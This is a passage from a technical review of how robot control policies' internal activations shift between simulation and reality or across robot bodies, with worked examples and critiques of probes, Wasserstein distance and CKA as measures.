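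The near-perfect accuracy also complicates the researchers' suggestion that policies did badly in the physics-only setting because they struggled to tell the domains apart. The classifier could tell them apart in that setting too, so the information was probably present but the policies did not use it well. Because the probe scores about 100% in every setting, its accuracy can't be used to tell a setting where alignment helps from one where it hurts.

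In a further experiment, Lei and colleagues trained policies with no pressure, moderate pressure or strong pressure to make the domains indistinguishable. With no pressure or moderate pressure, closer alignment of the activations went with higher success. Under strong pressure, the activations aligned closely but lost much of the information about the domain, and closer alignment went with lower success. Across all the policies, success rose and then fell as alignment increased. An engineer who measured only the distance between the two domains' activations would therefore not know whether a policy was aligned too little or too much.

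### The real-robot results

Lei and colleagues also compared several training methods on the real robot. Two of them align the activations from the two domains. One uses optimal transport, which matches points in the two sets of activations and penalises the distance between them. The other uses adversarial training, in which the network learns to produce activations that a domain classifier cannot tell apart. A third method adds an environment label to the inputs. Their own method combines this label with adversarial alignment, so that the label carries the information about the domain and the other activations can align.

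Each method had 30 trials per task at each of three mixing ratios. The study's published averages use only the best ratio for each task. The last column below averages all nine results instead.

| Method | Best result per task, out of 30 (nut, putting away, hanging) | Average of best | Average of all ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 11, 8, 6 | 8.3 | – |
| Ordinary cotraining | 17, 16, 13 | 15.3 | 11.6 |
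| Optimal transport | 17, 15, 11 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Adversarial alignment | 15, 14, 14 | 14.3 | 11.4 |
| Environment label | 15, 17, 14 | 15.3 | 12.1 |
| Combined | 20, 19, 17 | 18.7 | 15.7 |
| Combined, with blended estimates | 23, 22, 18 | 21.0 | 16.3 |

In the last row, the policy averages two estimates at each denoising step, one with the label and one without it. Its best average, 21 out of 30, is 70%, but the study's text reports "∼74%". The study also reports an average of 8.6 for real data only, but the three counts average 8.3.

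Choosing the best of three ratios after the trials favours lucky results, and the policy trained only on real data did not get this advantage. Across all three ratios, the combined method still did better, with 147 successes in 270 trials against 104 for ordinary cotraining. Chance in the trials is unlikely to explain a gap that large, although new training runs could change it. Neither alignment nor a label had much effect on its own.

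These figures are only a partial test of optimal transport. *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (2025) proposes alignment for handling real situations that have only simulated demonstrations. Lei and colleagues followed its implementation but left out the step that pairs simulated and real data in advance. Poor pairing could align situations that need different actions.

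Deng and Hanna (2026), in *BIFROST*, offer a more precise account of which situations should lie close together. They argue that cotraining alone does not guarantee that equivalent situations end up near each other, especially when the images and the physics differ a lot. They start from a distance between a state in simulation, s₁, and a state in reality, s₂:

d(s₁, s₂) = max over actions a of [reward difference + γ × distance between the next states].

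The factor γ, which is less than 1, gives later differences less weight. The best total reward achievable from the two states can differ by at most d. Because d does not depend on appearance, it would be small for a drone with a new coat of paint. It would be large for the hovering drone with a water bottle, even before the drone's readings changed.

The true states are unknown on a real robot, so Deng and Hanna approximate this distance using recent observations and actions. They restart the simulator from a configuration seen in reality, replay the real robot's actions, and train an encoder to give the two records similar representations. They then train the policy only in simulation. One drawback of the approximation is that the encoder learns to match each pair even when the same push moved the object further in reality than in simulation, whereas the exact distance would keep such a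 pair apart.

### A policy that never trained on the target

For a policy trained only in simulation, w is 0, so the formula gives the target data no weight, and the three cases have different implications. If the activations are disjoint, a cotrained policy can rely on its real demonstrations, but a simulation-only policy has no nearby data and must extrapolate. If the activations overlap, the simulation-only policy acts as it would have in simulation, which is right only if the physics are similar enough. In the structured case, its activations may differ in a way that identifies the robot as real, but it hasn't been trained to act differently in response.

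A detectable difference between domains is therefore not in itself a fault, but a policy can benefit from the difference only if it has learned how to act in each domain. In the planar-pushing study, success on the real robot fell almost abruptly as the share of real data in training approached zero, which suggests that this learning matters a great deal.

Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *One Phase Is Enough*. They trained two policies with the same architecture entirely in simulation, then ran them unchanged on a real arm. One learned from camera images by reinforcement learning, and the other learned to copy a teacher that had access to the simulator's exact object positions. Their success rates in simulation were similar.

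| Task | Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | Reward | 82.3% | 20 of 30 |
| Inserting a peg | Copying a teacher | 78.5% | 7 of 30 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | Reward | 99.3% | 23 of 30 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | Copying a teacher | 93.6% | 9 of 30 |

The researchers fitted a density model to each policy's activations in simulation. They then calculated how likely the activations from 30 real rollouts were under that model, relative to those from held-out simulated rollouts. Both policies' activations were less typical on the real robot, but the reward-trained policy's were closer to its simulated ones.

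Two policies are too few to establish a general relation between typical activations and success. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a failing robot gets into unusual positions, which produce unusual activations. The difference persisted throughout the rollouts, which makes it less likely that late failures explain all of it. The researchers also chose which checkpoint to report using five real trials of each, so results on the real robot influenced the selection of the policies, though not their weights.

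Saito, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VLaRL*, altered the activations themselves and transferred models in the opposite direction, from the real robot to simulation. They fine-tuned vision-language-action models on 32 real demonstrations per task, froze them and ran them on simulated images. They also trained a small network, called a mapper, to move the activations from simulated images towards those from real ones before the activations reached the part of the model that outputs actions.

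The mapper raised success in simulation for both models on all four tasks. For one of them, Flower, success at pushing a block rose from 32.5% to 42.5%. The model's weights and the simulator's physics stayed the same, so the gain must have come from the changed activations. This is stronger evidence that shifted activations can harm a frozen policy than a correlation would be. But the mapper learned from successful demonstrations and took into account how far each had progressed, so besides undoing the shift, it may also have moved the activations towards those of a rollout that was going well.

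Even without the mapper, Flower pushed the block successfully more often in simulation than on the real robot it had trained on, where its success rate was 22.5%. An engineer who judged the two platforms by how familiar their activations were would have expected the opposite. The simulated task may have been easier.

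## What changes when the robot's body or dynamics change

When a frozen policy moves to a robot with a different body, its activations may have to change for it to succeed. The last layer's weights are fixed, so the same input activations always produce the same command. Suppose one drone hovers at half thrust, while a lighter one with the same motors hovers at a third. A policy that can hover both drones must have different activations on the second, even if both are motionless at the same height.

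A change in activations doesn't show that the policy has adapted, because a saturated unit or a moved camera also changes activations without making the command more suitable for the new body. An engineer who sees a shift therefore has to find out whether it reflects adaptation or something else.

### How a changed activation can be the right one

A drone can work out its own thrust-to-weight ratio, r, from how it responds to commands. If the policy commands a fraction u of maximum thrust, a level drone accelerates upwards at

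a = g(ru − 1),

where g is 9.8 m/s². Rearranging gives r = (1 + a/g)/u.

Suppose engineers recorded the reference set on a drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 2, which hovers at 50% thrust, and then run the policy on a drone with a ratio of 3. At 50% thrust the new drone accelerates upwards at 4.9 m/s², and the formula gives 1.5/0.5 = 3. Velocity readings are noisy, so combining many of them is safer than relying on one. In this example, a recurrent unit stores the current estimate of the ratio and closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the new value at each step, with 100 steps a second.

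| Time on the new drone | Unit's activation (estimated ratio) | Thrust commanded for hovering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.00 | 50% |
| 0.1 s | 2.65 | 38% |
| 0.2 s | 2.88 | 35% |
| 0.5 s | 2.99 | 33% |

After half a second, the unit's activation is far from its reference value, but the drone is hovering correctly. A detector that compared this unit with the reference set would therefore raise an alarm when the policy had begun to fly well. Saito and colleagues improved success by moving activations back towards familiar ones, but doing that to this unit would make the drone climb.

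### A drone policy that infers what it is flying

Eschmann and colleagues trained their drone policy in a way that encourages this kind of inference. They first trained 1,000 feed-forward teachers, one for each simulated quadrotor, and then trained a single recurrent policy to copy each quadrotor's teacher. The policy can tell which teacher to copy only from how the drone responds. A policy without memory would have to fly every drone cautiously enough for the least capable one.

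This explains why a linear probe recovered the thrust-to-weight ratio so accurately from the policy's 16 hidden activations. Its mean squared error was 0.047, or a typical error of about 0.2 in a ratio that went up to 5 in training. The probe has only 17 adjustable numbers, so it can't have memorised 1,000 drones. In a simulated recovery from a 90-degree tilt, the estimate quickly reached the right range and then kept improving.

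The policy also adapted during real flights. When the researchers rested a tool on top of a flying drone, the drone returned to its target height and stayed there. To hold that height, the policy had to command more thrust than before at the same position and velocity. It could carry that difference from one step to the next only in its hidden state or through the previous motor command, which is one of its inputs. In either case, the activations that determine the command must have changed and stayed changed while the tool was there.

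In another test, a pilot accelerated a drone to 4.5 m/s and then switched the policy on in mid-air. Switching the policy on resets its hidden state, so it starts with no information about the drone. Activations from the first few steps on a new drone therefore show little about how the policy will handle that drone.

A recurrent policy's inferences can also be wrong. Eschmann and colleagues suspect that their policy relies too heavily on velocity readings, which would explain why late readings made some drones bob up and down. Suppose a drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 2 receives commands that alternate between 45% and 55% thrust, so its acceleration alternates between −0.1g and +0.1g. If a delay pairs each acceleration with the wrong command, the formula gives 0.9/0.55 = 1.64 and then 1.1/0.45 = 2.44. Both are plausible ratios for a drone, so a detector that checked only whether the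 estimate was in the usual range would miss the error.

The probe result comes from simulated flights of the 1,000 training quadrotors, so it can't show whether the hidden state encodes the ratio equally well on a drone the policy has never flown. One could test this directly on four of the real drones, for which the researchers give approximate ratios of 1.75, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.9. The test would apply the probe, unchanged, to hidden states from these drones and check whether larger errors in the estimate go with worse flying.

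Such a test would reveal little about crashes, because the policy flew all ten drones well. Its tracking error on a fast figure-eight ranged from 0.17 to 0.29 metres. A better case might be the simulated drone with a ratio of about 12, whose height the policy controlled poorly. That drone tracked very well when the researchers capped its ratio at 5, the highest in training, which suggests the extreme ratio caused the error. One could check whether the hidden state stops reflecting the ratio somewhere above 5.

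### Adapting from a fixed stretch of history

A policy can adapt without recurrence. In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained policies for Cassie, a human-sized, two-legged robot. At each step the network receives a short and a long record of past sensor readings and commands. An encoder trained together with the rest of the policy condenses the long record. After training only in simulation, the policies made the real robot walk, run and jump without further tuning. With one of them, the robot ran 400 metres in 2 minutes 34 seconds.

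The record has a fixed length, so old readings eventually drop out of it. If it covered two seconds, a stumble would directly affect the activations for only two seconds, although the robot might still be moving differently afterward as a result. In a recurrent policy, the effect would fade gradually instead.

According to Li and colleagues, the policies adapt both to lasting differences in dynamics and to brief changes, such as a foot touching the ground. If so, a walking robot's activations change with every step, even on a familiar body. Comparisons between two bodies should therefore use moments when the same foot is on the ground. Otherwise, the ordinary difference between standing on the left foot and the right could look like an effect of the new body.

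A policy can succeed on a changed body without identifying the change. Li and colleagues found that training on many different tasks made policies more robust, separately from the effect of training on varied dynamics, and helped the robot yield to a disturbance instead of resisting it. A policy may therefore cope with a slightly heavier leg because its usual commands still work well enough, and its activations may change little beyond what the robot's altered movement causes.

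### A shared code for humanoid movements

Every quadrotor has four motors, so a quadrotor policy's inputs and outputs fit any quadrotor. Humanoids differ in the number and arrangement of their joints, and a frozen network with 23 joint inputs can't directly accept readings from a robot with 27 joints.

*CROSSBFM* (Do, Phuong and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with an encoder that has 33 joint slots and eight slots for body parts such as knees and feet. Each joint slot has a flag that distinguishes a joint at angle zero from a joint the robot lacks. However, some slots are for joints that none of the paper's robots have, such as head joints, so the training signal never corrected the weights on those joint angles, as with a unit that stays off throughout training. A new robot with a moving head would fit the encoder, but its head angles would pass through untrained weights.

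The encoder outputs a latent, a vector of 256 numbers that specifies a movement. The researchers started from a model that another group had trained on the Unitree G1 humanoid. They converted recorded human movements to the joints of the G1 and three other humanoids, the M3, N1 and T1. They then trained the encoder to take the other robots' versions of a movement and produce the latent that the G1 model gave for the same moment. Each of the other three robots has a separate policy, called a tracker, that turns the latent and the robot's sensor readings into joint commands.

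To test the encoder on an unseen robot, Do and colleagues trained it on two of the three humanoids and ran it on the third. They measured the cosine similarity between its latents and those of the G1 model, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They also measured how closely the robot's joints followed the movement in simulation. The table gives the joint errors, converted to degrees.

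| Humanoid left out | Latent similarity | Joint error with it left out | Joint error with all three in training | Joint error with random latents | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 0.63 | 10.5° | 9.4° | 19.3° | 89.3% |
| N1 | 0.59 | 12.8° | 7.8° | 19.0° | 55.5% |
| T1 | 0.25 | 16.5° | 9.6° | 17.5° | 12.8% |

The last column is the improvement over random latents, divided by the improvement from an encoder trained on all three robots. For the T1, the reported uncertainty is ±10.3 percentage points, so its latents were barely more useful than random ones.

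The researchers attribute the pattern to body shape. The M3 and N1 resemble each other, so when either was left out of training, a similar robot remained in the training set, whereas the smaller T1 had no close match. That is plausible, but three robots are very few, and even among them similarity is only loosely related to how much of the gap was closed. The similarities of the M3 and N1 differ by only 0.04, but one closed 89% of the gap and the other 56%.

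A cosine similarity of 0.25 is well above chance in 256 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity within about 0.06 of zero, but it was still of little use to the tracker. Do and colleagues suggest that a tracker tolerates errors in the latent as long as the latent stays within the right group of behaviours. An error that turned one kind of walking into another might do little harm, while an equally large error that turned walking into jumping would ruin the movement.

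The experiment tests only part of a change of body, because the researchers had trained each tracker on the robot it controlled, and only the encoder was used with an unfamiliar robot. The encoder also computes latents from the movement the robot should follow, not from what the robot is doing. A heavier arm or a weaker motor would therefore leave the latent unchanged, and the tracker would have to deal with the difference.

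Another of their experiments shows that the same latent can be wrong for a different body. They specified behaviours with reward functions, such as one that rewards raising an arm. Latents computed for the G1 scored 0.145 on the M3 and 0.177 on the N1. Latents computed from each robot's own movements, with reward thresholds scaled to its body, scored 0.508 and 0.523. For example, a hand height of 1 metre on a medium-sized robot might become 0.82 metres on a smaller one. The new thresholds probably account for some of the gain, but matching the G1's latents perfectly would still not have been the right goal for these tasks.

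### Human hands and robot arms

A human hand differs from a robot gripper more than most robots differ from one another. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a VLA, π0.5, on recordings of both. They tracked people's hands with cameras and treated the movements as if they came from another robot. For each task, half the fine-tuning data showed people in the situation the researchers wanted to test, and half showed the robot doing something similar. In one task, the robot data showed eggs being put into cartons, but only the human data showed them being sorted by colour.

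| Task | What only the human data showed | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows are success rates, the third is the share of objects put in the right place, and the last is sorting accuracy. Each experiment had 20 to 40 trials. The gain on the dresser would be about 1.7 standard errors with 20 trials per policy, and about 2.4 with 40. The gains on all four tasks together are more convincing than the gain on any one task.

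Human data helped only the models that had been pretrained on a broad range of robot data before fine-tuning, and it helped most when that range included other types of robot. Kareer and colleagues plotted activations from the last layer of each model's vision-language part. The points for human and robot data formed separate groups in models with little pretraining, but the groups overlapped when pretraining was more varied. The researchers concluded that diverse pretraining leads a model to represent human and robot actions in a shared way, which lets it learn from human data.

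The plots are weak evidence for this. They use t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close but doesn't reliably preserve the sizes of groups or the distances between them. The plot can also change with the method's settings. Human and robot activations that overlap on the plane may still be separable in the full space. Lei and colleagues could tell simulated from real activations almost perfectly even though the two lay close together, and a probe might separate human from robot activations here in the same way.

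Each point is also the average of 200 vectors, and averaging can remove differences. If a unit's activations at two positions are 1 and 3 for a person and 3 and 1 for a robot, both average 2. Even a precise measure of overlap would not show whether overlap helps the model learn from people, since broader pretraining could improve both without one causing the other.

A later version of the study sorted failures into reasoning failures, where the robot attempts the wrong thing, and dexterity failures, where it attempts the right thing but fumbles. Kareer and colleagues found that human data reduced reasoning failures from 39% to 13% when clearing the table and from 62% to 23% on the dresser. Dexterity failures rose slightly on the first task and from 12% to 26% on the second, perhaps because the robot more often got far enough to fumble. In egg sorting, human data instead reduced dexterity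 failures and left almost as many reasoning failures as before.

On most tasks, then, the model learned more from people about what to do than about how to move. Overlapping activations in the vision-language part would fit that result, since two bodies can share a goal such as "put the necklace in the box" and still need different movements. An engineer checking whether a VLA will work with a new gripper should therefore also examine the layers that produce the movements.

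The model's pretraining and fine-tuning both included the robot used in these tests. The results therefore show how data from one body can help a policy on another that it has already been trained on, which is easier than running on a body it has never controlled.

### Measuring alignment across bodies

Researchers can check alignment more directly by measuring it in the full space. One method is retrieval, in which they take one body's vector for an action and find the nearest vectors from another body. If those come from the same action, the two bodies' vectors are aligned.

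Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SALA*, used retrieval to examine latent actions, short codes for what changes between two video frames. A network that learns these codes only by reconstructing video may group them by background instead of by action. To prevent this, the researchers trained the network to bring the codes for human clips closer to those for robot clips with similar written descriptions. "Grasp the cup", for example, is closer in meaning to "grasp the bottle" than to "place the cup". After this training, a clip of a person sweeping the floor retrieved clips of a robot sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Without the descriptions, the nearest robot clips had nothing to do with sweeping.

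Using simulated clips of one robot arm, the ARX-X5, they also calculated how much of the variation in the codes for pairs of actions came from the action and how much from the scene. Alignment raised the median share due to the action from 0.41 to 0.67 and lowered the share due to the scene from 0.14 to 0.04. These figures are evidence that the codes represent actions, but not that the codes match across robot bodies, since all the clips show the same arm.

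The effect on another robot's success is more relevant to transfer. Jin and colleagues trained policies for a different robot, the Aloha-AgileX, using many videos of the ARX-X5 and a smaller set of demonstrations from the Aloha-AgileX itself. They ran each policy 100 times on each of 50 simulated tasks, first in ordinary scenes and then in scenes with random changes.

| How the codes were aligned | Success in ordinary scenes | Success in changed scenes |
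|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 75.5% | 36.8% |
| Both robots' codes moved towards each other | 73.5% | 46.8% |
| Only the ARX-X5's codes moved | 80.2% | 48.6% |

Each figure comes from 5,000 rollouts, so chance in the trials can't explain the gain of nearly 12 points in changed scenes, though retraining the policies might alter it. The middle row shows that the direction of alignment matters. In ordinary scenes, its result was lower than with no alignment. The target robot's codes had been trained to reproduce its own actions, and pulling them towards another robot's codes probably made them worse at that.

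A separate network computes these codes from a present and a future frame, so they are not the activations of a running policy. The policy learns to predict them during training. A code that matches across two robots gives the policy a better training target, but the policy could still behave badly on a robot it had not trained on.

Researchers can also check whether the robot's physical state can be read from the activations on each body. In *Kepler-Encoder-v0.1*, Singh, Pooranakumaran and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on camera images, joint readings and force readings from four types of robot arm. During training, they hid one kind of input and had the encoder predict its representation from the others. They then gave it only images and tested how well the joint and force readings could be recovered from its output.

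Force is the hardest quantity to predict, because a gripper pressing hard on a table can look the same as one resting on it. The features of an ordinary vision network predicted no more than a tenth of the variation in force on any robot. The output of the researchers' encoder did significantly better on every arm with a force sensor, though they describe the accuracy as modest.

Singh and colleagues also compared the shared encoder with encoders trained on a single robot. The shared encoder matched each single-robot encoder on that encoder's own robot and outperformed it on the others, where the single-robot encoders did very badly. It kept this advantage even with no more training data than they had, so the variety of robots seems to matter, not just the amount of data. But all four robots were in the shared encoder's training data, so the comparison doesn't show how it would do on a fifth.

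The encoder can also check whether a robot's readings are consistent with each other. It predicts one kind of input from the rest, and a large error suggests a problem. This method detected readings outside the normal range with an AUROC of 0.90, but the AUROC fell to 0.69 when the researchers swapped in individually normal readings from a different scene. A new body can easily cause this kind of mismatch. For example, if the new robot's forearm is 5 centimetres longer, its joint angles and camera images may each look familiar, but the hand in the image is 5 centimetres from where those angles would have put it on the old robot.

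## Comparing activations before the robot is allowed to act

Replay lets engineers compare a frozen policy's activations on a new platform with those on the old one without the risk that the policy breaks something. A person drives the robot by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer stores the sensor readings. The engineers then feed the stored readings to the policy, log its activations and discard its commands.

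### Making comparable recordings

A recording has to include every input the policy receives in use. The policy in *FreeSpeed* (2026), a method for changing how fast a robot carries out a learned task, takes eight consecutive observations, so single observations would not be enough. A recurrent policy needs each sequence from the first step, because its activations depend on earlier inputs.

Some policies, such as the *RAPTOR* drone policy, also receive their own previous command. In a replay, this input must be the command the robot carried out, not the one the policy would have chosen. For example, the drone from the previous section has a thrust-to-weight ratio of 3, so it accelerates upwards at half of g when a person commands 50% thrust. If the policy would have commanded 40% and the engineers insert that figure, the estimated ratio becomes 1.5/0.4 = 3.75. A policy that infers the ratio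 would then have activations suited to a drone with a ratio of 3.75 instead of 3.

Engineers should first check that the replay software reproduces the logged commands from one of the policy's own old rollouts. With a diffusion policy, the replay must start from the same random sequence as the rollout. Replay software that swapped the red and blue channels of the images would fail this check.

The next step is to match the recordings from the two platforms so that both sets cover the same tasks and similar object positions, with the same person driving. If the reference set came from the policy's own rollouts and the new recordings from a person, part of any difference in activations would come from driving style.

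The phase of the task also has to match. For example, a unit's activation might be 0 while the gripper approaches a cup and 1 while it holds the cup. If the old robot spends a quarter of its time holding the cup and the new one spends three quarters, the average activation rises from 0.25 to 0.75, even though the unit takes the same two values on both robots. Engineers can avoid this by comparing each phase separately. They should mark the phases by events, such as the gripper touching the cup, rather than by elapsed time, because a slower arm reaches the same phase later.

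Before fitting anything, the engineers assign each whole rollout to either a training or a test group. They then compare the new platform's activations with the reference set from the old platform. As a control, they repeat the comparison with a second sample from the old platform, recorded on another day and equal in size to the new platform's sample. The two samples from the old platform will differ somewhat because of lighting, wear and chance, so the new platform's difference from the reference set is evidence of a platform shift only if it is larger.

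### Which layers to log

A VLA has too many activations for engineers to store and compare them all. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for the ones that matter by blocking connections inside two models. While a model generated an action, they stopped it from using the activations at the image positions or at the text positions. The table shows success on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks, across 200 rollouts.

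| Model | Nothing blocked | Image positions blocked | Text positions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.5% | 0% | 39% |
| OpenVLA | 58% | 1% | 0% |

With the text blocked, π0.5 did as well as before on three other sets of tasks, while OpenVLA failed every time. In OpenVLA, the text comes after the image in the input, so the text positions can take up visual information. An engineer who logged only OpenVLA's image positions could therefore miss much of what determines the action.

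The important layers also differed. Blocking the image positions around a single critical layer reduced π0.5's success to 4%, whereas blocking the text at any of several layers reduced OpenVLA's to zero. These tests identify activations that the models need on simulated tasks, but a new platform may disrupt others. It would be sensible to log the output of the image encoder and the last layer before the action, as well as the layers identified by these tests.

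To save space, engineers often pool activations, usually by averaging them over all positions in the image. If an image has 256 positions and a unit's activation changes by 5 at just the one showing the gripper, the average changes by only about 0.02. Pooling can also hide the movement of a cup from one side of the image to the other. Storing a separate activation for each position around the gripper and the object avoids both problems and takes a moderate amount of extra space.

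Averaging over the steps of a diffusion policy has a similar drawback, since a change of 1 at only the last of ten denoising steps changes the average by 0.1. Engineers can instead log a few steps separately and use the same random starting sequences for both platforms. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) avoided the randomness by logging the vector that the policy computes from its observations before denoising begins. That vector can't reveal a fault that arises only during denoising.

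### Training and judging a domain probe

A domain probe's held-out accuracy is the share of test activations it assigns to the right platform. Guessing gives 50% if each platform supplies half of them.

Consecutive frames of a rollout are nearly identical. If engineers divided the frames at random, the test set would contain near-copies of training frames, and the probe could score well by identifying individual rollouts, even if the platform made no difference. Splitting by rollout prevents this, but the test frames are still correlated, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

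Suppose a probe classifies 148 of 200 test frames correctly, or 74%, and the frames come from 10 rollouts of 20 frames each. For n independent frames, the standard error of a guessing probe's accuracy is √(0.25/n). With 200 frames this is 3.5 percentage points, so the result is 6.8 standard errors above chance. But if the probe tends to be right or wrong about a whole rollout at once, the frames carry less information. The effective number is

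n_eff = 200 / (1 + 19ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the probe's being right on one frame and on another from the same rollout.

| ρ | Effective number of frames | Standard errors above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 6.8 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.5 |

In the last row, the 200 frames come from only 10 independent rollouts, so the result could easily be luck. A simple, cautious alternative is to count the probe's majority prediction once per rollout. A probe guessing at random would get at least 9 of 10 rollouts right about 1% of the time, and at least 8 right about 5% of the time.

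Lei and colleagues' probes showed that engineers can't tell from accuracy alone, even when it is near-perfect, whether a difference is harmful. The control helps a little, because 95% accuracy on the new platform means little if the same kind of probe can tell the two samples from the old platform apart with 90% accuracy.

A linear probe trained to tell the two platforms apart can have low accuracy even when the activations differ. For example, two units may have the same sign on the old platform and opposite signs on the new one, although each unit looks unchanged on its own. A probe with a hidden layer can detect this difference, given enough rollouts.

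### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance does measure the size of a shift. For a single unit with n activations from each platform, one sorts both lists and averages the differences:

W = (1/n) Σ |x_(i) − y_(i)|,

where x_(i) and y_(i) are the i-th smallest values. For {0, 1, 2} and {1, 2, 6}, the differences are 1, 1 and 4, so the distance is 2. Whole vectors can't be sorted, so one has to search for the best pairing of points.

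Finding that pairing takes longer as the samples grow, so some researchers calculate the distance for each dimension separately and take the average. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) does this for joint positions, joint velocities and actions. This shortcut misses changes in how the dimensions vary together. If two units' activations are (0, 0) and (1, 1) on one platform and (0, 1) and (1, 0) on the other, each unit takes the values 0 and 1 on both platforms, so the averaged distance is 0 even though the full distance is 1.

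Units with a wide range of activations can dominate the result, so engineers should first rescale each unit on both platforms using its average and standard deviation in the reference set. Normalising each platform separately would make activations of {0, 1, 2} on one platform and {10, 11, 12} on the other identical.

A Wasserstein distance has no natural threshold, and even two samples from the same platform will be some distance apart. *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (2026) addresses this with a permutation test on how many goals a robot reached in each of 18 simulated and 18 real trials. The test shuffles the labels "simulated" and "real" among the trials many times, recalculates the distance each time, and counts how often the new distance is at least as large as the original. The same test works for activations.

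A permutation test on activations should shuffle the platform labels of whole rollouts, because shuffling single frames would treat correlated frames as independent. Three rollouts per platform are too few. They allow only 20 ways to assign the labels, and swapping the two platforms leaves the distance between their activations unchanged, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 10%. With five rollouts per platform, the minimum is 2/252, or 0.8%.

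### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare layers of different networks. Let X and Y be two tables of activations, with one row per situation and one column per unit. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if the situations have the same pattern of similarities in both tables, and 0 if the two tables' columns are uncorrelated. With one unit per table, it is the squared correlation between the two columns.

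Matching rows of the two tables must refer to the same situation. Two robots never see exactly the same scene, so engineers have to pair their frames by task, phase and object position. *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity* (2024), a study of networks that estimate a person's pulse from video, warns that mismatched examples can make a CKA comparison of two datasets less clear.

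CKA also ignores some changes that matter to a frozen policy. Kornblith and colleagues designed it to disregard rotations and overall rescaling of the activation vectors, because two separately trained networks may arrange the same information differently. A frozen policy's next layer has fixed weights, so it can't adjust to either change.

The table below compares the measures for a unit that follows a cup's position. On the old platform, its activation is 0 with the cup on the left, 1 in the centre and 2 on the right. Probe accuracy is the highest accuracy any classifier could reach on these six values.

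| New activations (left, centre, right) | Best probe accuracy | Wasserstein distance | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6 | 67% | 2 | 0.89 |
| 2, 6, 1 | 67% | 2 | 0.04 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 100% | 10 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 |

The last row could come from a camera that mirrors its image. All three measures indicate a perfect match, but the arm would reach to the wrong side.

Ordinary CKA can also be misleading for large layers. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) shows that it approaches 1 even for unrelated data when units far outnumber samples. For two unrelated tables with P units and N samples each, the paper's approximation reduces to P/(P + N + 1). With 200 frames, this gives 0.07 for a layer of 16 units, 0.72 for 512 units and 0.91 for 2,048. The paper recommends a debiased version,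 which stays near 0 for unrelated data, and a control that shuffles the rows of one table. In its comparison of image networks with magnetic recordings of brain activity, ordinary CKA was no higher for the correct pairs than for shuffled ones.

With robot data, the control should shuffle whole rollouts. *PAIR* (2026) compares a VLA's internal vectors with the demonstrated actions. It takes two frames from each of 25 rollouts per task and compares the CKA score with scores from shuffled rollouts. This also prevents differences between tasks from raising the score.

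Even a carefully calculated CKA score is weak evidence of how a network behaves. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers removed parts of a network's representation and CKA stayed high even after accuracy had fallen by more than 15%. In another, researchers set the CKA scores of several layers to values they chose while hardly changing the networks' behaviour.

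### Do these measures predict performance?

Lei and colleagues found that cotrained policies with closer activations usually succeeded more often, but not when only the physics differed. In an earlier and much larger study, *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (2022), Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues trained 240 image encoders for a three-jointed robot finger that touches or pushes a cube. Each encoder compresses a camera image into ten numbers. They froze the encoders and trained more than 10,000 policies on their outputs, all in simulation.

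For each encoder, the researchers also trained small networks to read the joint angles and the cube's position, rotation and colour from the ten numbers. The accuracy of these networks on unfamiliar images predicted which policies would do well under a similar shift, and accuracy for the cube's position and rotation contributed most to the prediction. Measures taken only on familiar images did not predict success on images unfamiliar to the encoder. Training a policy to reach the cube took about 1,000 times as much computing as training the small networks.

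The score also predicted success on the real finger, where Träuble and colleagues tested 960 of the policies without further training. They then chose 50 policies whose encoders scored well on real images and tested them on cubes of other colours. About 80% brought the finger within 5 centimetres of the cube. They ran no low-scoring policies in this second test, so only the first test provides evidence that the score matters.

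The score ranks encoders and does not measure the distance between platforms. However, engineers with a single frozen policy could adapt the idea by training a probe to read the cup's position from activations on the old platform, then applying it unchanged to labelled frames from the new one. With the mirrored camera, the probe would place the cup on the wrong side, which the engineers would notice at once.

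CKA has given a less direct clue in astronomy. In *Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys*, Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to estimate properties of the universe from one simulator's maps, then tested them on maps from another. Networks trained on maps of total matter did equally well on both simulators, but those trained on maps of gas temperature failed on the second. For one property, the share of variation explained (R²) fell from 0.99 to 0.16.

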